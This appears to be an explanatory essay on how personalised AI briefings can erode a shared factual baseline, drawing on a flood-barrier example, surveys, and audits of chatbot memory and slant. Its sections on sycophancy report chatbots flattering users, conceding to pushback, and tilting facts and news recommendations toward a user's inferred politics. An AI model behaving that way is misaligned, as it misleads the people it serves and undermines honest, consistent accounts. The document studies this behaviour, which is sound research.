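# Epistemic fragmentation when every party receives a differently framed AI briefing

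## What an AI briefing is and what a shared factual baseline would be

An AI briefing is an account of an issue that an AI system writes for a particular reader who must form a view or make a decision. Voters, councillors, civil servants and negotiators can get one in seconds from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The system may personalise its answer using stored memory, a profile, a stated role or the earlier conversation. People in politics have always read different newspapers and trusted different advisers, but a newspaper has many readers, and a rival can buy a copy. A personalised briefing may have only one reader, and the people who later have to vote, argue or negotiate with that reader may never see it. The worry is that they then lose their shared factual baseline, which is the set of factual claims that all parties to a decision accept and know the others accept.

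### Four briefings about one flood barrier

A hypothetical river town has to decide whether to build a flood barrier. A consultant reports six findings. The barrier would cost €40 million. Upkeep would add €500,000 a year. It would protect 900 homes in the old town. Without it, the river has a 2% chance of flooding the old town in any given year. That chance will probably double by 2050, though the consultant's range runs from almost no change to more than triple. In a severe flood, the barrier would push water towards 60 homes on the opposite bank, raising the level there by about ten centimetres.

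The mayor wants the barrier. The opposition leader has campaigned against new borrowing. The chief engineer would have to build the barrier, and a resident lives in one of the 60 homes across the river. Each gives the study to an AI system and asks for a one-page briefing, and each system has some information about who is asking.

One of the briefings might contain a false statement. If the resident's briefing wrongly lists 600 homes on the opposite bank, anyone with the study can find and correct the error.

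The pages can also differ in selection, meaning which true findings they include. Every sentence on both pages is correct, but the mayor's page covers the 900 homes and the rising risk and omits the opposite bank. The opposition leader's page covers the price, the upkeep and the 60 homes.

Framing is how a briefing words, orders and emphasises what it includes. For example, a 2% yearly risk of flooding is also a 98% chance of a year without a flood. If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of at least one flood over thirty years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. From the same finding, one briefing could tell a homeowner that their house will almost certainly stay dry this year, and another could tell them that the odds of a flood before they pay off a thirty-year mortgage are nearly even.

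Finally, the pages can differ in stated confidence. The mayor reads that the risk will double by 2050, the engineer gets the full range of estimates, and the opposition leader reads that such forecasts are highly uncertain.

Only the false statement is an error in the ordinary sense. A fact-checker compares each sentence with the evidence, so they can't mark a sentence that was left out. Nor is leaving things out a fault in itself, since any one-page account of a long study omits most of it. With framing, both versions of the number are right, and there is no neutral wording to compare them with. Stated confidence is a borderline case. Attributing "will double" to the consultant is false because it misreports what the consultant said. But if the AI system makes the forecast itself, the sentence may well come true. The fault would show only across many forecasts, if too many of the unhedged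 ones turned out wrong.

In practice, AI answers can leave out a lot without containing any verifiable factual errors. The US nonprofit States United put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search in two rounds. In the first round, in autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a verifiable factual error, according to its report *AI and Elections* (2026). By early 2026 the testers found none, but ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Most of the gaps came from Arizona, where at least nine people were running and the filings were still changing. This is selection but probably not personalisation, since nothing suggests that ChatGPT tailored the omissions to the person asking. States United attributes them to systems that check the web only from time to time.

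### What the four would need to have in common

Now the four meet. A shared factual baseline could exist among them at three levels.

The simplest level is acceptance, meaning that all four would give the same cost and the same flood risk if asked separately. Mutual awareness also requires each of them to know that the others accept those claims. The mayor and the opposition leader might both know about the 60 homes while each assumes that the other has never heard of them, so the mayor keeps quiet and the opposition leader saves the point to surprise the mayor with later. (Common knowledge, in the formal sense, also requires each to know that the others know that they know, and so on without end.) The last level is a shared test, meaning that all of them accept the same way of settling a disputed claim, such as the town's river gauge or a second engineer whom everybody trusts. A shared test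 doesn't depend on the other two levels, because people who agree on nothing about the river can still agree on whose measurement will decide.

Voting seems to need the smallest shared baseline. The procedure of a referendum on the barrier works even if no voter knows what the others have read. But voters must accept the same claims about what is on the ballot, so that "yes" means the same €40 million barrier to all of them, and they must accept the count. Differences in their information about the barrier's merits can even help, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of picking the better option, and they err independently, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. If all 101 rely on one flawed briefing, they make the same mistakes and most of that advantage disappears. Separate briefings don't guarantee independence, because systems that draw on the same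 sources, or that flatter each camp, will produce correlated mistakes.

Bargaining seems to need mutual awareness. Suppose the mayor offers to postpone a new town hall in return for the barrier, and the opposition leader refuses. She may be holding out for more, or her briefing may have omitted the rising flood risk, so that she honestly thinks the barrier is not worth the money. The mayor has to guess whether to wait, improve the offer or send her the study. The two don't have to agree on the risk. If they know that they disagree, they can agree to build the foundations now and add the gates only if the river passes a set height within ten years. But they can only think of that deal if they know where their beliefs differ, and they can only carry it out if both trust the river gauge.

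Deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before they decide, starts from disagreement, so it can hardly require everyone to begin by accepting the same claims. It seems to need a shared test for settling disputed claims. When the resident insists that the barrier will flood her street and the mayor denies it, a public meeting makes progress only if both would accept the same source's answer.

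That may be scarce even before any AI system is involved. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, 12% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal government information about the environment, down from 21% in 2024. Only one in five thought it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. The trust question was about the federal government, and people may well trust their own town's engineer more.

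### Epistemic fragmentation

Mutual awareness fails most easily when people cannot see what others have read. The term for this condition, epistemic fragmentation, comes from research on advertising. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) begin by comparing a printed newspaper with its website. Everyone who buys the printed paper sees the same advertisements and knows that other readers see them too. On the website, advertisers target each reader using tracking data and inferred interests, so two people on the same page see different advertisements and neither can tell what the other sees.

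Their definition uses the term "personal context", which covers both the personal information about someone (who they are, where they live, what they value) and the content that the platform serves to them. Epistemic fragmentation is the lack of shared context that results when people cannot see one another's personal contexts. A later paper by Milano and Prunkl, *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, extends the definition beyond advertising to a state in which people have little or no access to others' personal contexts. It contrasts a seminar with YouTube. Everyone in a seminar room hears the talk and sees who else is hearing it, whereas a YouTube viewer may be alone while watching a video that the site has recommended to thousands of others.

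This matters to Milano and colleagues because the victims of a bad advertisement seldom report it. Complaints come instead from people like the financial adviser who reports a fraudulent tax service, or the teacher who reports a fashion advertisement that preys on teenagers' insecurities. Both know enough to spot the problem, and they see the advertisement when it runs in print or on a billboard. Once advertisers can target people in debt or teenagers, the adviser and the teacher never see it. The chief engineer in the flood-barrier town is in the same position. She is the person most likely to notice that the mayor's briefing left out the consultant's range, but she has no reason to read it.

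Epistemic fragmentation differs from a filter bubble, which is a personalised information supply that keeps a person from meeting differing views. Milano and colleagues give the example of a consumer who sees a wide variety of advertisements, and so is not in a bubble, but may have no information about what anyone else sees. Similarly, the mayor's briefing could set out the arguments for and against the barrier in full, and he would still not know whether the opposition leader's did too. A more varied supply of information would remove a filter bubble but not the fragmentation. This is why the remedies in the 2021 paper, from coarser targeting to an outright ban, concern what people can find out about one another's information as well as what reaches each of them.

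The paper makes a conceptual argument without measurements, and it concerns messages that people didn't ask for and barely remember. A briefing, by contrast, is a document that the mayor can print and hand across the table, or that the council can require everyone to attach to the minutes. Fragmentation among briefed people therefore depends a good deal on habit and procedure, more than it does among people scrolling past advertisements.

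### A chain that can break

The worry is that briefings differ, the differences change what people believe, nobody notices, and joint decisions suffer as a result. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence, because each could be false.

The four people in the town might get much the same briefing. AI systems may push people towards sameness, and *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI could damage collective reasoning, treats this as the better-established trend. According to the review, feedback loops between people and AI systems already drive homogenisation and "may potentially" lead to fragmentation.

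The pages may also differ while readers allow for the difference. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT after telling it that he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. He called it "kind of a people pleaser", so he was at least on his guard. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that pushes users further the way they already lean, leaving them more confident without having learned much. Batista was describing a possible effect, and Johnson is only one voter.

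People might also notice that their briefings differ. For example, the resident might mention the ten centimetres at the public meeting, and the mayor might ask where she got that figure. Even if nobody notices, the council may make the same decision anyway. An argument with several steps is less likely to hold than each step suggests. If each of four steps has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole argument holds about one time in four.

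### How many people this concerns

Estimates of how many people use AI for political information vary widely. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) puts the share of US adults who use AI for election information at 8% to 40%, "depending on how you ask". The low figure comes from the Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), in which 8% of 5,273 adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information about the coming midterms. The 40% figure comes from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

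Part of the gap arises because one election is a narrower topic than politics in general. In the polling firm Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56% of respondents said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics in general, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. A smaller share, 15% of voters, intend to seek political information from chatbots, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), which is based on a May survey by the firm Change Research.

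The answer options matter at least as much, as two Pew surveys show. In February 2026, Pew asked people whether they use chatbots, then asked the users, yes or no, whether they ever do so to get news. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) puts the result at 13% of all adults. In August, another Pew survey offered "often", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never". Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports 3%, 12%, 20% and 65%. Her headline figure is the 15% who do it at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, but it would be just as fair to include the "rarely" group and report 35%. Growth between February and August cannot explain the difference between 13% and 35%, because the same four options had already put the total at 25% in 2025. Apparently, many people who would answer no to a yes-or-no question will choose "rarely" when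 it is offered.

Search engines complicate the count further, because Google places AI-written summaries above its results and many people read them without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. In the February survey, 60% said they ever read them. Much of this contact will be too slight to count as a briefing.

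Logs of real conversations don't depend on what people remember or admit, but they show how many questions are political, not how many people ask them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites an analysis by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that political questions made up between 5% and 18% of queries in two collections, one from the chatbot Grok and one of donated ChatGPT conversations. Most asked for plain facts, such as the date of an election, which leave little room for selection or framing. Requests for help with a judgement are rarer. Among the 8% of U.S. adults who Pew found use chatbots for election information, two in five wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That is roughly 3% of all U.S. adults, a figure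 based on 427 respondents.

There is less data from outside the United States. In *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, the Korean blogger Lee (2026) reports that the Digital News Report 2026, an international survey, found that about 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, and 14% in South Korea, twice the share of the year before. All these surveys sample the general public, so they cover people like the resident far better than mayors, opposition leaders and chief engineers.

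## How one assistant gives different users different accounts

The mayor and the opposition leader might both upload the consultant's study to ChatGPT, type exactly the same request, and get different briefings from the same model. For each request, the software around the model assembles a longer text, called the context, and the model continues it. The context usually includes the developer's standing instructions, notes about the user, the conversation so far, the new question, and any documents or web pages the system has fetched. A difference in any of these can change the briefing.

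### Where two answers part ways

ChatGPT's memory feature carries information from old conversations into new ones. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. Users can add entries themselves, but the system had created 96% of these automatically. 28% of the entries contained information that EU privacy law classes as sensitive, a category that includes political opinions. Even with memory switched off, models can often still access the user's full name, rough location and usage data, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

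Users cannot easily predict which remarks an assistant will store in memory. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to get ChatGPT to store political opinions in new accounts. They typed the same statements up to ten times, and the system stored nothing. When they instead argued for abortion rights at length, an entry appeared after eight messages. The system then stored the bare statement "I support DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion) on the first attempt. The mayor would likewise have trouble predicting which of his complaints about the opposition would shape next month's briefing.

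The wording of a question also gives information about the person asking. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) compared users' political vocabulary with ChatGPT's in 7,674 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. They listed 60 pairs of American political terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", in which conservatives tend to use one term and liberals the other, and scored each side's vocabulary from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 points higher on average. Some of this is ordinary conversation, since a person who asks about the "death tax" expects an answer about the death tax. The conversations also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Still, an assistant can pick up a user's framing from the question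 alone, without any stored profile.

Users can also state their politics outright. Agência FAPESP reports that researchers in Brazil tested 21 models with a left-wing user, a right-wing user and a user whose politics were unspecified, and that every model changed its answers to some degree. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) raises the trade-off in a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), asking how far a model can respond to a user's direction while staying neutral about an election.

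Earlier turns of the conversation also affect the answer. If the opposition leader spends ten minutes complaining about the town's debts and then asks for a briefing, her complaints are part of the context. She can also object to an answer and get a different one. In a study that Tech Policy Press summarises, chatbots gave way to the user in 58% of interactions, although that count includes cases in which the user was right.

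Even an irrelevant conversation can change the advice an assistant gives. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, put unrelated, computer-generated chats before requests for personal advice. The chats contained nothing about the user, yet Llama 4 Scout became 15 percentage points more likely to give advice that found no fault with the user, and Gemini 2.5 Pro became 9 points more likely.

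Retrieval can also make the accounts differ. As Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet*, a model's training ends well before polling day, so anything current about a race has to come from web pages that the model finds and selects. The model writes its own search terms based on the context. If a user has spent ten minutes discussing municipal debt, a request about the barrier might lead the model to search for cost overruns, while the resident's request might lead it to search for flood damage. The two briefings would then draw on different pages before the model made any choices about framing.

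Finally, answers vary by chance. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and most chatbots then draw one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can affect everything after it. A briefing that opens with "The main risk" will probably discuss the river next, while one that opens with "The main cost" will probably discuss the budget. The mayor could ask the same question twice in a minute and get two different selections of the consultant's findings. This variation would leave him and the opposition leader with different briefings even without personalisation.

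### Why training on approval produces sycophancy

AI systems also tend to agree with or flatter the views they attribute to their users. The usual explanation for this tendency, called sycophancy, is the way developers train chatbots. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers and choose the one they prefer. Further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the training rewards agreement along with accuracy and clarity.

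A small preference can have a large effect. In a common version of the method, each answer gets a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The training raises the average score but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best solution multiplies the original odds of answer A against answer B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are their scores. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and in 55% of comparisons raters choose the one that agrees with them. The scores then differ by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that used to write each answer half the time would now write the agreeable one 88% of the time. Real training uses many other signals, some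 of them designed to reduce sycophancy, so the 88% is only an illustration.

Users do seem to prefer sycophantic answers. The Star's *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds* (2026) describes a study in *Science* by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which found that chatbots gave people too much support for their own actions. According to CJR, participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use those models again, creating what the researchers call a "perverse incentive" for developers.

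People also mistake agreement for neutrality. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes three experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Developers run their own political bias tests, and this finding is a good reason not to replace those tests with user ratings.

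A user who knows about the problem can only partly correct for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* shows why, using an economic model of an AI adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. Such an adviser tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. A sophisticated user can subtract the predictable part of the tilt but still learns less, because the advice depends less on the facts. If the opposition leader's chatbot would call the barrier overpriced at €40 million and also at €25 million, she learns very little from the word "overpriced", however well she understands the chatbot's bias.

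Some tailoring is deliberate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that ChatGPT should take a middle position by default but that users should be able to push it a long way. In his view, users who ask it to be conservative or "super woke" should get what they ask for. The mayor's request contains no such instruction. It is harder to say what happens when people simply ask about politics in an account they have used for months.

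### The Princeton field audit

Until recently there was little evidence on how one assistant's answers differ between users. Most auditors send questions through a developer's programming interface, where there is no user history. Chara Podimata, who helps lead an MIT project on AI systems' answers about elections, said in September 2026 that "we know relatively little" about how the information differs between users, according to MIT News' *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

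The Center for Information Technology Policy tested people's own accounts instead. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, it recruited 160 US ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent a set of political questions through each participant's account. The questions covered candidates' positions on issues, the effects of the current administration's policies and local election news. They also included direct requests for advice, such as which Texas Senate candidate to choose if the cost of living matters most to the voter.

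Each question was asked four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6.1 from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had used memory. Any lean in a judge should affect all four answers similarly and mostly cancel out when they are compared.

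The repeats let the auditors separate the effect of memory from chance. If a participant gets an answer rated 0 with memory and one rated −1 without it, memory may have caused the difference, but ChatGPT might have produced the same gap between two answers in the same setting. Asking twice in each setting shows how large the chance gaps are. If answers from the same setting differ by 0.6 points on average and answers from different settings differ by 0.7, only the extra 0.1 points can count as an effect of memory. With one answer per setting, the auditors would have reported the whole 0.7 as the effect of memory.

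The actual effect was about that small. An answer with memory and an answer without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The effect was largest for news questions. Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. Because these shifts go in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, they would put a typical Democrat's and a typical Republican's answers about 0.2 standard deviations further apart.

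The 0.12 measures movement in any direction, while the 0.10 measures only net movement towards the user's party, so opposite movements cancel. Memory may therefore change individual answers much more than the average tilt suggests. In two examples the researchers published, the change was much larger than average. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate.

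The judges found only 2 outright recommendations in 576 voting-advice answers. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance one time in four if memory made no difference. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to an audit passage quoted by the journalism site Nieman Lab (2026), but the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. A participant looking for bias would have had very little to notice.

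The results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. The participants were also people willing to install a browser extension that reads their ChatGPT answers. Because the researchers wrote the questions, the audit doesn't measure any slant that people introduce by asking in their own words.

A tilt of 0.10 standard deviations is too small to see in a single answer. But averaged over a hundred independent questions, chance variation shrinks tenfold, while a steady tilt stays the same size. For someone who asks a chatbot about politics every day, the tilt could become larger than the chance variation.

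### "AI Pandering"

Bisbee and colleagues studied what happens when a user argues with a chatbot. In January and February 2026 they had another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play five American political characters: a right-wing populist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and an anti-establishment progressive. Each character had a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version, and the researchers ran each of the fifteen versions 100 times. The characters discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, and with Grok. The researchers instructed them to win the chatbot over, but the characters never stated their ideology. A character ended the conversation with one codeword if it judged that it had succeeded and another if it judged that it never would.

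The chatbots came to agree with the character's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, according to the summary of *AI Pandering*. The characters rarely changed their own positions, so the agreement doesn't come from mutual compromise. But the figure is hard to interpret as a measure of sycophancy, because DeepSeek decided when it had won and the characters argued for different claims, some of them well supported. A chatbot can agree with the liberal that US elections are overwhelmingly secure and with the conservative that elections should be secure and transparent without contradicting itself.

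The recommended news sources are easier to compare. If Grok had ignored politics, each of the five characters would have received about 20% of its recommendations for any type of outlet. Instead, the populist received 52% of the recommendations for outlets that the ratings company AllSides places on the right, while the progressive received 2%. The progressive received 60% of the recommendations for outlets on the left, and the populist 3%. Users who follow such recommendations will also get different news outside the chatbot.

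The clearest test came at the end of each session, when the researchers asked the chatbots the same factual questions. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a direct no in about 60–70% of its answers to the populist character, compared with more than 85% for the centrist and liberal characters. Its other answers typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence, so the difference was mostly in how confidently it stated the answer. ChatGPT's answers on the main cause of global warming and on whether vaccines do more harm than good showed no ideological pattern.

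### Why the two results are so far apart

The 60–90% and the 0.10 standard deviations measure different things. The first is how often a chatbot ended up agreeing, with no comparison group of characters who asked without arguing. The second is how much memory changed an answer. The direct denials on illegal voting offer a fairer comparison. After a long argument, their rates differed by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points between the populist and the centrist.

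The users differed too. DeepSeek's characters expressed their politics clearly and consistently over many turns, and Bisbee and colleagues expect their estimates to be an upper bound for real users. The Princeton participants each sent single, neutrally worded questions from accounts that may have contained mostly recipes and work emails.

In the MIT and Penn State study by Jain and colleagues, 38 students each asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions over two weeks. The researchers then had two models explain policies on ten political topics, with and without the student's chat history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. The study calls excessive mirroring of a user's views "perspective sycophancy." History alone made no significant difference. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations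 moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it could infer nothing.

To test for flattery, the same researchers gave five models ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. Adding a memory profile raised the share of answers that found no fault with that person by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. A chatbot therefore needs some idea of a user's politics to slant a policy explanation their way, but not to flatter them.

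The slant is easier to see when the history is openly political. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, then asked it eight questions on other matters. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often with the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often with the Democratic one. Memory and hand-written instructions had similar effects. This was a small qualitative study of GPT-4o with three accounts, so chance may explain some of the differences.

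By this reasoning, the mayor and the opposition leader should expect more slant than the average Princeton participant, because their histories are probably full of local politics. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested politicians. Newer models may also behave differently from GPT-4o, as the result for GPT 5.1 suggests.

A slant score is also a poor guide to which findings a briefing includes. One briefing on the flood barrier could cover the 900 homes and the upkeep, and another the rising risk and the 60 homes across the river. Judges could call both balanced and score them zero, even though readers of one would learn none of the findings in the other.

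Neither the Princeton audit nor *AI Pandering* shows that anyone's beliefs changed. DeepSeek's characters did not represent real readers. The Princeton participants read the answers they received before sharing them, but the published results describe only the answers. To find out whether the slant affects beliefs, researchers would have to give comparable people the different versions and ask them afterwards what they think is true.

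## How officials, parties and states come to use separate AI systems

ChatGPT's memory makes answers differ as a side effect of personalisation. Institutions also make deliberate choices that cause their people's briefings to differ from everyone else's. A town hall, a party or a foreign ministry decides what information about the reader to give its AI system, which documents to connect and which company's model to use. Each choice would change the briefings on the flood barrier, even if no system had any information about its reader's opinions.

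### Role, documents and model

The town hall could give the chief engineer an assistant with a standing instruction to support the engineering department and concentrate on technical risk. Her page would probably include the consultant's full range for the future flood risk and the ten-centimetre rise on the opposite bank. The same model, if told to support the finance department, would be more likely to calculate that fifty years of upkeep adds €25 million to the €40 million price, before inflation and interest. Similarly, the OECD reports that the British government's communications staff have an assistant with ready-made prompts for their usual tasks.

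An instruction can also favor a position. If the mayor's office tells the assistant that building the barrier is council policy, the assistant will tend to write the case for building it, and a year later the mayor may not remember the instruction.

Such a line could even affect which factual claims a model accepts. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek a preset opinion of a world leader, from very unfavourable to very favourable, then asked how far each model agreed with false statements about that leader. The more favourable the preset opinion, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the story that Vladimir Putin kneeled before Xi Jinping in Moscow. GPT-4o's agreement with hostile falsehoods changed much less. Giving a model an opinion is more direct than telling it the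 reader's job, so these results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary role instruction.

Differences in document access can leave a gap in a briefing that its reader has no way to find. Suppose the mayor's system can search the town's internal files, which include a contractor's private warning that the price may reach €55 million. The opposition leader's system has only the published study, which doesn't mention the warning. Her briefing can't include it, and she can't discover the omission by checking the briefing against the study.

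An AI system may not use all the documents it has access to. Many systems search the connected documents for passages that resemble the question and give the model only those, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. For Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024*, testers gave the British civil service assistant Redbox ten transcripts and asked for a summary. Its first answer apparently drew on only six of them, though it still matched much of the testers' own analysis.

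The choice of model matters partly because each model's training data stops at a different date. If the river authority published a new flood map in early 2025, one model's data might include it and another's might not.

Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the US State Department switched its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1 after President Trump told agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products. The switch moved the cutoff of the chatbot's training data from June 2025 back to May 2024, so without a web search or an uploaded document, it had no information about who won the November 2024 presidential election.

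The order arose from a dispute over how the government could use Claude, not from a judgment about which model briefs diplomats better. PBS reported that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether such national security decisions were based on "careful analysis or political considerations."

### Tools in government and diplomacy

Redbox let British civil servants upload documents, choose between GPT, Claude and Gemini, and ask for a summary or a redraft. About 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's office and the science and technology department (DSIT) were using it in April 2025, when DSIT published an official record of the tool. Redbox did not search the web, and its developers added as few instructions of their own as possible because detailed ones had led to confusing answers in unusual cases. Differences between two officials'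 summaries would therefore have come mostly from the papers they uploaded, the questions they asked and the models they picked.

The government's Incubator for AI built Redbox, which more than 6,000 people used, and retired it in 2025 because departments could by then get Copilot and Gemini. The Incubator's Parlex tool searches the parliamentary record and helps officials prepare ministers. The Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office have had it since November 2025, and it has more than 700 active users. The Incubator has also released software that connects other AI systems to the parliamentary record, so an opposition party could search the same debates with its own model.

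The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) turned its version of Redbox into a set of specialised tools. One checks the clarity and evidence of draft submissions, the papers that civil servants send to ministers for a decision. Another, a negotiation planner for trade precedents, was still in development in February 2026, according to Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*. They quote a policy adviser who called the checker "an independent pair of eyes". The comment is encouraging, but it isn't an evaluation of the tool.

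The Incubator mentions published evaluations of only one of its tools, Consult, which sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes. It found that Consult consistently matched human performance. DBT (2025) planned to evaluate Microsoft's Copilot by interviewing staff, watching them do the same task with and without Copilot, and weighing its costs against its benefits. This would show whether Copilot saves time, but not whether it gives two officials different accounts of the same policy.

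Other governments have made different choices. OECD's *The Interministerial AI Assistant* (2026) describes a single chat assistant for public servants across France's ministries. Irish departments allow civil servants some AI tools but forbid using them to generate answers for members of parliament or journalists, according to Hosford's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (2026).

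The US Senate has approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available*. Two senators' offices can therefore prepare for the same hearing with different models. No public test seems to compare the three on that kind of work.

The largest documented deployment is GenAI.mil, the US Department of War's AI platform, which has 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million (Fortune, 2026). It can search the web and the documents that users upload, which already numbered 6.9 million by May (CDO Magazine, 2026). The platform opened in December 2025 with Gemini and has since added ChatGPT and Grok. Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents this as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". Two officers who each ask only one system will miss the differences that either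 could partly see by asking all three. DefenseScoop reports that some users and experts criticised a seeming lack of rigorous evaluation before the launch.

StateChat has reached 62,000 State Department employees, who use it for research and for drafting cables, the formal reports that diplomats send home. TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page from the federal fund that put $18.2 million into the project, says that users report saving an average of two hours a week and that 96% would recommend the tool to a colleague. Two hours a week for 62,000 people would come to about 6.4 million hours a year, but the fund projects savings of nearly 2 million hours for 2026, so the average probably describes only some of the users. None of these figures measures whether the chatbot's research is accurate or balanced.

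Humanitarian negotiators bargain with governments and armed groups for access to people who need aid. For *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 negotiators and watched 18 others work on a real, anonymised case, first with ChatGPT and then with a prototype the researchers designed. The prototype reads a case file and lists the facts the parties agree on, the facts they contest and the norms they share. It also estimates how far each side could compromise. Eight of the 18 already used chatbots for negotiations at least a few times a week.

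Only one side has seen the list of agreed facts, although it looks like a shared factual baseline. Unless the negotiator checks it with the other side, it is a guess about what they accept. Negotiators can edit the list, and those in the study were fairly relaxed about AI errors because they expected to catch them. They worried more about confidentiality, Western bias and relying on the tool too much, and one wanted to know why an AI system picks particular documents for its answer. The study is a kind of public evaluation, though a qualitative one, and its main finding is that negotiators prefer help with their own analysis to a recommended strategy.

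### Chatbots with a political side

Much less is publicly known about the tools parties use internally. There is better evidence about chatbots that companies offer to the public with a political slant in mind.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compares ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok with two chatbots from conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. In 2025 the researchers gave all seven systems two quizzes that place people on a political scale. They asked each question three times, each in a new conversation, and normally entered the most common answer.

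Arya scored as strongly conservative on both quizzes. On a scale from 0 to 100, it rated Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the others rated both parties 50 or didn't answer. This shows that a company can change a chatbot's stated opinions. But Arya was inconsistent, and its three answers to the same question didn't all match on 42.5% of the questions. If two of the three answers agreed in each of those cases, two users who asked once each would get different answers to about 28% of the questions. Conservatives who all switched to Arya might therefore still get different accounts.

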